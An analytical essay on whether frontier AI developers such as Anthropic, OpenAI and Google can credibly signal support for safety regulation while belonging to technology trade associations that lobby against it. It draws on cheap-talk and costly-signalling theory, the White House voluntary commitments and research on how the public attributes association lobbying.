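# Whether safety-focused AI developers can dissent credibly inside broad technology associations

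## The developers, the associations and where they disagree

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three have warned of catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also belonged to broad technology associations, which lobby governments on behalf of dozens of firms. Some of that lobbying has opposed bills written to address catastrophic risk.

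A legislator may hear a developer call for safety rules and, in the same week, receive a letter opposing them from an association the developer helps fund. Whether the developer can show that it is sincere depends partly on how these associations work and how much the developer and the association disagree.

### How an association gets its money and its positions

A trade association is a non-profit organisation whose members are companies, usually in one industry. The members pay yearly dues, and in return a permanent staff follows legislation, drafts letters, testifies at hearings and files court briefs in their collective name.

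BSA, an association of business-software companies, received $16.2 million of its $29.3 million in revenue from dues in the year to September 2024, according to its public tax return, *Form 990*. Another $10.2 million came from settlements, since BSA also pursues companies that run unlicensed software. It had 48 members in June 2024, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The average member thus paid about $340,000, and its departure would have cost BSA a little over 1% of its revenue. Microsoft, however, paid more than a tenth of all dues in the following financial year, the only member to do so.

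A board drawn largely from member companies usually sets an association's priorities and budget. BSA reported 56 employees and 35 voting directors, who were unpaid and worked about an hour a week. The same person can sit on more than one board. Aparna Bawa of Zoom was a BSA director that year, and TechNet, another association, lists her appointment as its chair in its *Member Announcements*. Below the board, committees of members' government-affairs staff discuss bills and comment on drafts by the association's employees.

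Much of the practical power lies with the staff who draft an association's positions. According to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, a federal policy committee meets every month, and staff lobby for "member-endorsed positions". But TechNet's state team worked on 808 bills in 2025, more than 65 a month, and members cannot have debated each one at length. Staff must be drafting most positions by applying settled principles, with a member stepping in when a bill matters to it.

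Many associations say that they act by consensus, but they can use the word even when a member openly disagrees. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) opposed three bills on chip exports. A spokesperson called this the "broad consensus position" of the membership, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, although Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI over them. By contrast, the corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, have no vote on its positions and no veto over them, and the group does not claim to speak for any one of them, by its own account in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* profile.

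### The main associations and who belongs to them

Eight bodies come up repeatedly in American AI policy. TechNet is a network of chief executives and senior executives with lobbying teams in Washington and the state capitals. ITI had 80 member companies in June 2026, from chip makers to frontier developers. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the consumer electronics business and runs the yearly CES trade show. Members of BSA, the Software Alliance, include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) covers software, data and information companies.

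The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) dates from 1972 and has offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom. Both CCIA and NetChoice lobby and litigate. NetChoice favours light-touch regulation and, according to its *About Us* page, has sued states including Maine and Maryland over internet laws. The last association in the group is Chamber of Progress.

Membership is hard to establish because associations announce arrivals more readily than departures. TechNet announced OpenAI as a member in one batch of recruits and Anthropic in the next. Neither announcement is dated, but in TechNet's *Member Announcements* both come after a retrospective notice on recruitment in 2022, so neither company joined before the end of that year. BSA (2024) announced OpenAI's membership on 3 July 2024. Chon (2024), in *OpenAI to join Washington lobbying group BSA*, described the step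 as part of an effort to gain influence in Washington. OpenAI was still a member around June 2026, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*.

Mike Flynn, testifying for ITI before a Senate committee on 11 June, named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as members (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). He also cited Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses advanced models to secure critical software, as an example of ITI members' work. Reuters had already listed OpenAI as an ITI member in March (*Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026).

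The evidence on Google and Meta, which also trains large general-purpose models, is older. Both were on a TechNet membership list that the campaign group Tech Oversight consulted in January 2022, according to its *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024). Google was a member of Chamber of Progress in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

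| Developer | Association | Joined | Latest dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TechNet | End of 2022 or later | None after the undated announcement | TechNet |
| Anthropic | ITI | By June 2026 | Left in September 2026 | Axios |
| OpenAI | TechNet | End of 2022 or later, before Anthropic | None after the undated announcement | TechNet |
| OpenAI | BSA | July 2024 | Member around June 2026 | MLex |
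| OpenAI | ITI | By March 2026 | Member in September 2026 | Axios |
| Google | ITI | By June 2026 | Member in September 2026 | Axios |
| Google | Chamber of Progress | By August 2025 | Member in August 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Google | TechNet | By January 2022 | Member in January 2022 | Tech Oversight |
| Meta | TechNet | By January 2022 | Member in January 2022 | Tech Oversight |

A developer may belong to other associations without any announcement, and the TechNet memberships in particular may have lapsed since.

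### What the developers say and what the associations ask for

In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Each company has since published a framework for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and tightening safeguards as those capabilities grow. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI declared its support for rigorous testing of powerful systems and strong safety standards in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026).

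These statements come from interested parties and are too general to commit a company to much. ITI could endorse much of the same language. Flynn asked Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that assesses frontier models, in law and to increase its funding. Differences appear when a bill turns the general aim into a legal duty or a ban on certain sales.

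The associations' most consistent request is for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They argue that a single national rule would spare companies a patchwork of state ones. In its *Comments for the Record on the Federal Trade Commission Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), NetChoice told the commission that non-binding guidance was no replacement for preemption by statute. BSA wants a narrower version, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. A company that fears catastrophe could sincerely want preemption if the federal law were strict, but a weak federal law would leave frontier developers with fewer duties than before.

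Several developers also agree with their associations on preemption. OpenAI, Google and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress in August 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic has more often been the exception, and Axios noted that it had split from OpenAI and Google on AI safety legislation. Most of the cases of dissent come from Anthropic, mainly because the other developers agree with their associations more often.

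The associations mostly favor restraint in imposing new duties, though to varying degrees. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Connecticut SB 5* (2026) argued that the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws already dealt with AI's risks, and recommended that legislators pass only the bill's educational parts. BSA has been more accommodating. Its *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to a Colorado task force, praised that state's AI Act for concentrating on high-risk uses and for separating the developers of AI systems from the companies that deploy them. But the act deals mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so BSA's praise is little evidence of its attitude to rules on catastrophic risk.

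Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework and its SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, drew wide support from the associations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including TechNet, ITI, SIIA and NetChoice. Meta and Microsoft signed on under their own names. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, but TechNet had already announced OpenAI and Anthropic as members.

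The industry divides differently over export rules. In his June testimony, Flynn objected to the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track exported AI chips, arguing that it would feed foreign fears of American government control over the technology. He also argued that Congress should leave the details of export controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them, rather than fix them in statute for years ahead. He wanted looser controls than the bills' supporters do, but he did not argue for abandoning them. ITI backed increasing the bureau's budget by $215 million, or roughly 90%, and wanted allied countries to restrict chip-making equipment alongside the United States.

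An association can take the formal position "oppose unless amended" on a bill, which means it opposes the bill as written and specifies the changes that would end its opposition. It counts as an opponent until the sponsor makes those changes. The changes may only fix the drafting, or they may remove the bill's main duty, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much safety regulation an association would accept. The same is true of a developer that asks for amendments in its own name. Anthropic and the broad associations took clearer sides on California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices.

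### Why one company can hold both positions

Members pay for an association's lobbying as a bundle, so they cannot fund the tax work and decline the letter on AI safety. For most technology companies, the rest of the bundle is valuable. In June 2026 TechNet (2026) was fighting a proposed tax on software in California and data registration fees in New Jersey. CCIA was urging European leaders to reject a 3% levy on digital services. ITI wanted faster permits for energy projects and action against adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. Technology companies have also lobbied together for decades for skilled-worker visas.

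Copyright matters especially to companies that train models on large amounts of text and images. In June 2024 Chamber of Progress began a campaign to defend the legality of training on copyrighted works, according to a Hollywood Reporter article that Currier quoted. A developer that wants strict rules against catastrophic misuse can also want this training to be legal.

The most vivid case is in procurement, where Anthropic itself needed support. In early March 2026 the US Defense Department moved to designate it a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute. ITI wrote a letter of concern on 4 March, without naming the company. On the same day CCIA, BSA, SIIA and TechNet sent a joint letter to the White House warning of the consequences of designating "any one American company" (CCIA, 2026). TechNet (2026) announced a court brief with CCIA, ITI and SIIA on 16 March. In April, SIIA, CCIA and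 others argued that the government had skipped steps Congress required and retaliated against protected speech, according to MLex's *Trade associations support Anthropic's challenge to US risk designation* (2026).

The associations had their own reasons to support Anthropic. Any member that sells to the government could face the same treatment, and Reuters described Amazon and Nvidia, both ITI members, as major backers of Anthropic. Even so, the episode gave Anthropic the public support of its competitors' lobbyists, which a single company cannot easily get on its own. Anthropic left ITI six months later over a disagreement about chips.

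Companies faced the same trade-off over climate policy. In Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024), a former sustainability chief at a technology company said such a company stays in a business chamber whose climate policy it dislikes because the two are "very aligned" on cyber security, data privacy and tax, and those benefits outweigh the disagreement. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, called this reasoning a "cop-out", since associations depend on corporate fees and companies can tell them to stop. BSA's accounts only partly support his argument. Dues are its largest source of income, but a member of average size could threaten to withhold only about 1% of BSA's revenue, so Freed's advice suits Microsoft, or several members acting together, better than a lone dissenter.

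A developer that disagrees with an association on catastrophic risk can try to change the association's position from within (voice), remain a member but dissent publicly under its own name, leave (exit), or never join. It can also work through a narrow coalition, limited to frontier developers or to firms that share one policy aim. One such coalition is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's members were using it in April 2026 to share information about distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). With or without any of these steps, a developer can publish a list of the issues on which it and its associations disagree.

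## What makes dissent credible: cheap talk and costly signals

A member or possible member of an association dissents when it identifiably departs from the association's position on a specific policy. The dissent is credible when it gives observers good reason to think it more likely that the developer wants the policy it says it wants. Credible dissent can still be mistaken, since a company may sincerely favour a bad bill.

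Several things look like dissent but fall short of it. When an employee objects to a draft letter on an association's committee call, nobody outside the call can observe the objection. Silence is visible but ambiguous, because the developers that did not endorse Senator Cruz's AI framework may have disliked it or may have been content to let their associations support it. A general warning, such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk, does not name a policy, so it does not depart from any association's position.

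Brand positioning is harder to tell apart from dissent, because a marketing department can use the same words. A reputation for safety may help a company win cautious customers or recruit researchers who worry about AI. After Anthropic loosened its safety policy in early 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She also thought it had concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now. Her criticism does not settle whether Anthropic is sincere, since a company can profit from a reputation it deserves. But talk about safety is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about sales would talk about safety too.

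### Why statements are weak evidence

Cheap talk is a statement that sincere and insincere speakers can make equally easily. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons describe it as unverifiable, non-binding and not directly costly. Listeners can still learn from it if they and the speaker want roughly the same thing.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, where the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. The more similar their preferences, the more the receiver can learn. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when their interests are identical, and the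 receiver learns nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

A legislator and a developer usually share some interests but not all. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the developer may want somewhat lighter rules. The developer could credibly report that a risk is "high" or "low", but the legislator would be unwise to rely on a finer estimate, because the developer has a reason to understate it slightly.

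Statements about a developer's own motives are worse evidence, since almost any developer wants legislators to think it is sincere. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants the highest possible bond rating whatever its finances. It would make the same claim in every case, so a rating agency learns nothing from it.

Not all lobbying statements are pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A company that publicly supports a bill while its lobbyists work to defeat it runs some risk of exposure, so its statement falls between the two.

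### Who is listening

The audiences for a developer's dissent observe different things. Legislators and their staff meet lobbyists and can ask a developer exactly which clauses it would accept. Employees can compare a public post with what the company does internally. Fellow members hear the arguments on committee calls, while most of the public sees only headlines.

The same act can therefore convince one audience but not another. A blunt objection on a committee call may persuade fellow members, who know how much goodwill the company lost by raising it, but a legislator may never hear of it. Employees who run an expensive testing programme may see it as proof of sincerity, while outsiders may be unable to tell it from advertising. Anyone can observe a resignation from ITI, but a person who has never heard of the association will not know what the company gave up by leaving.

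Credibility also depends on whether the audiences hear the same message. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, one speaker addresses two listeners, either separately or together. For example, a firm may want bond raters to think it is rich and a trade union to think it is poor. Neither should believe what the firm tells it in private, but both may be able to believe a public statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one audience would hurt it with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

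A developer may want legislators to think it welcomes a strict rule, and fellow members of its association to think it will help them resist one. In private, it can reassure both. If it backs the rule in public, it loses goodwill among fellow members, and legislators have more reason to believe it.

Publicity can also prevent honesty, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their examples include a letter of recommendation that its subject will read, and treaty talks that become posturing when every statement is public. A developer might admit to a legislator that it could afford a testing requirement, but not in front of its competitors.

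*Lobbying with two audiences* extends the model to claims that a speaker can prove. Mutual discipline then disappears, and a speaker may reveal everything to each listener in private but not in public. Similarly, a developer that kept the amendments it sent to its association might show them to a legislator's staff but refuse to publish them.

### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

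A costly signal is an action that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, in which employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be.

In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

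A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the basic wage of 1 whenever *y\** is above 1, so the applicant forgoes it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

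Being taken for a productive applicant is worth 1 here, the difference between the two wages. For a developer, let *b* stand for the value of being believed, which might include access to legislators, influence over drafting and the trust of its staff. An act separates the two types of developer when:

*cost to a sincere developer ≤ b < cost to an insincere developer*

Expense alone does not make a signal credible. If an act costs sincere and insincere developers the same, and both gain *b* from being believed, then either both have reason to take it or neither does. The net cost of a political act can differ between them because they want different outcomes. A sincere developer that helps pass a safety law gets a law it wants, which offsets part of its spending, while an insincere developer spends the same amount and gets a law it would rather avoid.

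Insincere developers may also gain more than sincere ones from being believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from a reputation for restraint, because the reputation gives it time. Similarly, an insincere developer could gain more from an invitation to help draft a bill, if it used the invitation to weaken the bill. Dissent would then be credible only if an insincere developer would lose more from it than this larger benefit.

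Spence also distinguished signals, which people can choose to acquire, from indices such as age, which they cannot change. A developer's lobbying record is closer to an index, since the company cannot change what it has already done. Spence's signals may also work for one kind of job and not another. Similarly, a developer that quits an association over chip exports gives good evidence of its views on chip exports, but weaker evidence of its views on state disclosure laws.

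Frontier developers have an advantage over Spence's job applicants because they can build a reputation for honesty. Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to do this, but developers lobby every year, so policymakers may not listen to them later if they make a false statement now.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislator thinks a developer has a 30% chance of being sincere. Out of 1,000 such developers, 300 would be sincere and 700 insincere. If 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones publish a statement in favour of regulation, that makes 270 sincere and 560 insincere publishers. A developer that publishes the statement therefore has a 270/830, or about 33%, chance of being sincere.

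Now suppose 60% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones do something costlier. That makes 180 sincere and 70 insincere developers, so the probability that a developer who does it is sincere rises to 180/250, or 0.72.

| Invented case | Sincere developers who do it | Insincere developers who do it | Probability of sincerity if done | Probability of sincerity if not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
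| Statement | 90% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Costlier act | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 1.125 for the statement and 6 for the act. About fifteen statements would match the one act if each were independent evidence, but posts from the same communications team are not independent.

A developer gains little by making the statement but loses a lot by withholding it, which may be why almost every developer makes one. Failing to send the costly signal also suggests insincerity but doesn't prove it, since 120 of the 750 developers that don't send it are sincere.

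Audiences with different starting opinions will still disagree after seeing the same act. A critic who began at 0.1 should move to 0.4, and an employee who began at 0.5 should move to about 0.86.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides costly signals between states into two kinds. A government sinks costs when it pays up front, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes backing down harmful to itself, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. A developer sinks costs when it pays for a campaign in favour of a bill. It ties its hands when it promises to support the bill and its staff or customers would punish it for backing out.

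Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. He acknowledged that the model's reasoning for ruling out bluffing does not hold in every real case.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. Instalment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender recovers some or all of them by following through. A developer would incur a reducible cost if it built the incident-reporting system required by a bill that the legislature had not yet voted on. If the bill passed, the company would have paid early for something it needed anyway.

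Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that its signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
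| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, except where the sender could recover the cost by following through. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Participants also trusted talk more than strict theory would justify, with 54% in the sunk-cost experiment finding the free threat credible. The participants were online volunteers judging imaginary countries, and legislators who deal with a company for years may react differently. Still, the results are discouraging for a developer that hopes to prove its sincerity with small gestures.

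Tying its hands also has a weakness as a signal, because a company can often reverse its commitments. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A sincere company could reason this way, and it would then have a strong motive to seek a law that also bound its competitors. An insincere company could offer the same explanation, so a company's conduct when such a law came up for a vote would be better evidence than its explanation.

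Patell and Guest describe a further problem they call type shift. Signalling models usually assume that the sender's aims stay fixed, but leaders change and so do their aims. An act that proves a developer sincere in 2026 may be a poor guide to what the company will want under new management, or once it is far more powerful.

### Advice that runs against the adviser's bias

Legislators also judge advice by what they expect the adviser to say. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a decision maker can rationally prefer a biased source, even when biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

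Advice can be more persuasive when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a legislator sees a 50% chance that a rule is needed. A neutral adviser recommends the rule 80% of the time when it is needed and 20% of the time when it is not. An adviser who dislikes regulation recommends it 40% of the time when it is needed and 5% of the time when it is not. The neutral adviser's recommendation raises the probability that the rule is needed to 80%, while the biased adviser's raises it to 89%. If the biased adviser opposes the rule, the probability falls only to 39%, because the legislator expected opposition.

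A legislator expects an association to call a new duty too burdensome, but a developer's request to be put under that duty is surprising, provided the legislator is right about the developer's interests. The request may not be surprising if the duty would hurt smaller rivals more than the developer.

Legislators should also tolerate only so much bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a loyal adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. As the bias grows, the leader may at first drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually replaces the informed one. Frontier developers know more about their models than any legislator does, but legislators could still stop listening to them if their bias is too great.

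### Which acts are hardest to copy

The separating condition suggests a rough ranking of a developer's possible actions, from the easiest for an insincere firm to copy to the hardest. The ranking is a judgement based on the model, not a measurement.

| Act | What an insincere firm pays to copy it | When copying is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post about AI risk | Staff time | Almost always |
| General call for regulation | A little goodwill among fellow members | When no bill is under discussion |
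| Endorsement of a named bill | More goodwill, and a higher chance of a law it does not want | When the bill is certain to fail or certain to pass |
| Money for the bill's supporters | The money, and a higher chance of the unwanted law | When the firm is rich and the money changes little |
| Resignation from an association | Lobbying help on other issues, and standing | When the firm has its own lobbyists or gets little from membership |
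| Acceptance of a binding duty | Compliance, penalties and lost freedom for as long as the duty lasts | When the duty only requires what the firm already does |

A company that resigns saves its dues, so much of what it loses is standing, meaning its influence with fellow members on other issues. Endorsements are the signal whose strength depends most on circumstances. Anthropic's support for named bills, for example, is stronger evidence where the bill had a real but uncertain chance of passing.

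A rich firm is a hard case for this order because it can easily afford to give money whether or not it is sincere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that being believed is worth $50 million to a developer and that it gives $20 million to a campaign for a safety law. An insincere developer would copy the gift if the money had no effect on the law's chances. But if the gift raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the law would cost the insincere developer $5 billion, the gift would add $50 million in expected costs. The total cost of $70 million would exceed the benefit, so the insincere developer would not give. If the gift raised the chance by only a fifth of a point, the total would be $30 million, and the insincere developer would still gain by copying it.

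The size of a political donation, including one from Anthropic, is a poor measure of its credibility. A better measure is how much the money improved the chances of a law that an insincere donor would fear. For a rich firm, a donation with little political effect is less credible than endorsing a bill that might pass.

The other acts are more credible signals. A rich firm can replace an association's lobbyists with its own, but resigning would still risk losing the kind of backing that Anthropic had in its dispute with the Defense Department. A binding duty is the hardest for a rich firm to absorb, because its cost can grow with the business. A rule that delayed a new model by a month, for example, would cost a large seller more than a small one.

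Some sincere developers will also refuse the acts of dissent that would hurt them most. A duty that bound only one company might drive its customers to less careful rivals, and the company could lose more than it gained by being believed. Rejecting such a duty while supporting the same duty for everyone does not prove that a developer is insincere.

### What voluntary promises are worth

A voluntary promise commits a company more than a general statement does, but less than a binding duty. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of "tying hands". How strongly they bind the company depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and penalise the company for it.

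The best evidence comes from the commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company that it had met each one by the end of 2024.

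The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of a model.

A company could get a low score without having broken its word, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. The companies had not promised to publish their evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and some had good reason to keep security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced them. Some promises, such as one to "commit generally" to advancing privacy, were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide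 for themselves what would count as keeping them.

Even with these limits, the scores show that a signature alone was a poor guide to which companies would later provide evidence that they had acted. Companies that scored 13% and 83% had made the same promises. The date of signing was a better guide, as the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its practices were already closer to the commitments.

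Companies also did best where disclosure helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government's AI safety institute. An insincere company would have less reason to take these last two steps than to advertise its models' abilities.

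The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found the same weakness in developers' other voluntary commitments, including their own safety policies. Companies report on themselves without outside verification and can revise their promises unilaterally, and competition gives them a reason to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish that evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing.

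## What outsiders can infer from an association's lobbying

A company that signs a voluntary promise does so in its own name, but when an association sends a letter on behalf of dozens of companies, outsiders have to guess which of them wanted it. Attributability is how easily outsiders can tie a lobbying position to one firm. It is high when a company testifies for itself and low when an association testifies on its behalf.

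Flynn was speaking for 80 companies when he objected to the Chip Security Act in his Senate testimony for ITI. One of them was Anthropic, which later left ITI because of its own support for the bill. A senator relying only on the testimony could easily have counted Anthropic among the objectors.

Low attributability also hides members' efforts to change an association's position. A member that argues against a letter in committee may get the wording softened, but outsiders see only the final letter and cannot tell who softened it, or whether anyone did. The member can describe its efforts afterwards, but a member that never objected could make the same claim.

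Journalists sometimes list an association's members when they quote it. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government quoted Chamber of Progress opposing state AI laws and named Google, Apple, Amazon and the investor Andreessen Horowitz as members. Readers may well have taken the quotation as those companies' view, although the group's corporate partners have no vote on its positions.

Members can even be blamed for a position they didn't know about. In 2025 an association of German family businesses lifted its ban on contacts with the AfD, a far-right party. Major media outlets then asked member companies to explain themselves, though some had not known about the association's stance (Zinnbauer 2025, *How poor governance and opacity in business associations can blindside member companies*). The first members soon left (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Family-business association lifts ban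 on contacts with far-right political party AfD*). Such cases seem to arise only after a scandal, which most association letters never cause.

### Why a company might prefer to stay in the background

Some companies want their lobbying to be hard to attribute to them. Toenshoff (2026), in *Collective irresponsibility*, argued that firms do their unpopular lobbying through associations to protect their reputations, and do their popular lobbying themselves.

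Her opening example is the European Union's debate over stricter limits on exhaust emissions, which began in 2020. Volkswagen opposed the limits but made no public statement and left the lobbying to the European and German carmakers' associations. Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, answered the public consultations and arranged meetings with policymakers in its own name. Volkswagen was not short of staff, since it had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch. But Volkswagen has public shareholders, sells to ordinary drivers and had already been through an emissions scandal. Bosch is owned by a foundation and a family, and its parts business sells to other companies.

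A year later the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. By then Volkswagen had ambitious plans for electric cars, and it lobbied for strict carbon targets under its own name.

An association protects its members from public backlash partly because outsiders cannot tell which of them wanted the position it lobbied for. Even if outsiders blamed every member equally, no member would look worse than its competitors, and an angry customer would have to give up the whole industry's products instead of switching brands. The association itself has little to fear from the public because its income comes from its members.

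### How firms' climate lobbying compares with their associations'

If the theory is right, firms that sell to the public should look greener than the associations they belong to. Toenshoff tested this with data from InfluenceMap, a non-profit that scores the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies. A score of 100 means a company's lobbying fully matches the Paris Agreement's goals, and 0 means it does not match them at all. InfluenceMap also scores the associations each company belongs to, and gives more weight to those the company has closer ties to, such as a seat on the board.

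She subtracted each company's association score from the company's own score, then compared this gap for companies that sell to the public in competitive markets (about 38% of the sample) with the gap for the rest. It was more than 7 points wider for the consumer-facing companies, a large difference given the scores' standard deviation of about 13. Within a single sector, it was about 5 points wider.

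Part of the gap came from the positions firms took. When a company and its associations both took a position on the same topic, consumer-facing companies had the greener one in 72% of cases and other companies in 63%. The rest of the gap came from when firms stayed silent. Toenshoff estimated how often companies did so at different points on InfluenceMap's scale, which runs from −2 (clearly against climate policy) to 2 (clearly in favour).

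| Association's position | Consumer-facing companies silent | Other companies silent |
|---|---|---|
| Against climate policy (−1.5) | 33.5% | 26% |
| For climate policy (1.5) | 4% | 10.5% |

Consumer-facing companies were about eight times as likely to keep quiet when their association lobbied against climate policy as when it lobbied for it. Other companies were about two and a half times as likely to do so.

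The pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, as Toenshoff acknowledges. The data record topics rather than individual bills, so a company and its association may have been talking about different proposals. The data also do not show what the silent companies wanted. Some may have agreed with their association, and others may not have cared enough to say anything.

### What people did when they learned who had lobbied

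The theory also assumes that the public treats a company's lobbying differently from an association's. Toenshoff tested this in a survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read that air travel produces a lot of carbon dioxide and that governments were debating policies to limit it. The 2×2×2 design varied whether they also read about lobbying by an airline that opposed climate policy, an airline that supported it, and an airline association that opposed it. This made eight groups, including one that read nothing about lobbying.

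Participants then imagined booking a holiday in another European country. Four of their choices were between the two airlines. In one the prices were the same, and in the other three the airline that opposed climate policy was cheaper by €4, €8 or €30. In two more choices they could take a slower train for the same price as a flight.

| Lobbying that participants read about | Change in the share choosing the pro-climate airline (percentage points) |
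|---|---|
| Opposing airline only | +28 |
| Supporting airline only | +28 |
| Both airlines | +38 |
| Association only | No significant change |
| Association and opposing airline | About +21 |
| Association and supporting airline | +30 |
| Association and both airlines | +36 |

People who learned only about the association's lobbying did not switch from one airline to the other, because they had no way to tell the two apart. They also did not switch to the train or become more willing to fly less in future. They did object to the lobbying, since both airlines became less attractive to them, but neither airline lost any business as a result.

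The airline that supported climate policy gained about as much public credit when its association was lobbying against that policy as when the association wasn't mentioned. A company can therefore get credit for public dissent without leaving its association, but it gets none for arguing inside the association, where the public can't hear it.

The experiment varied who had lobbied, but not who belonged to the association or paid for its campaign, so it did not test how people judge a dissenter that pays dues. Participants might have judged the greener airline less favorably if they had read that it was funding both sides.

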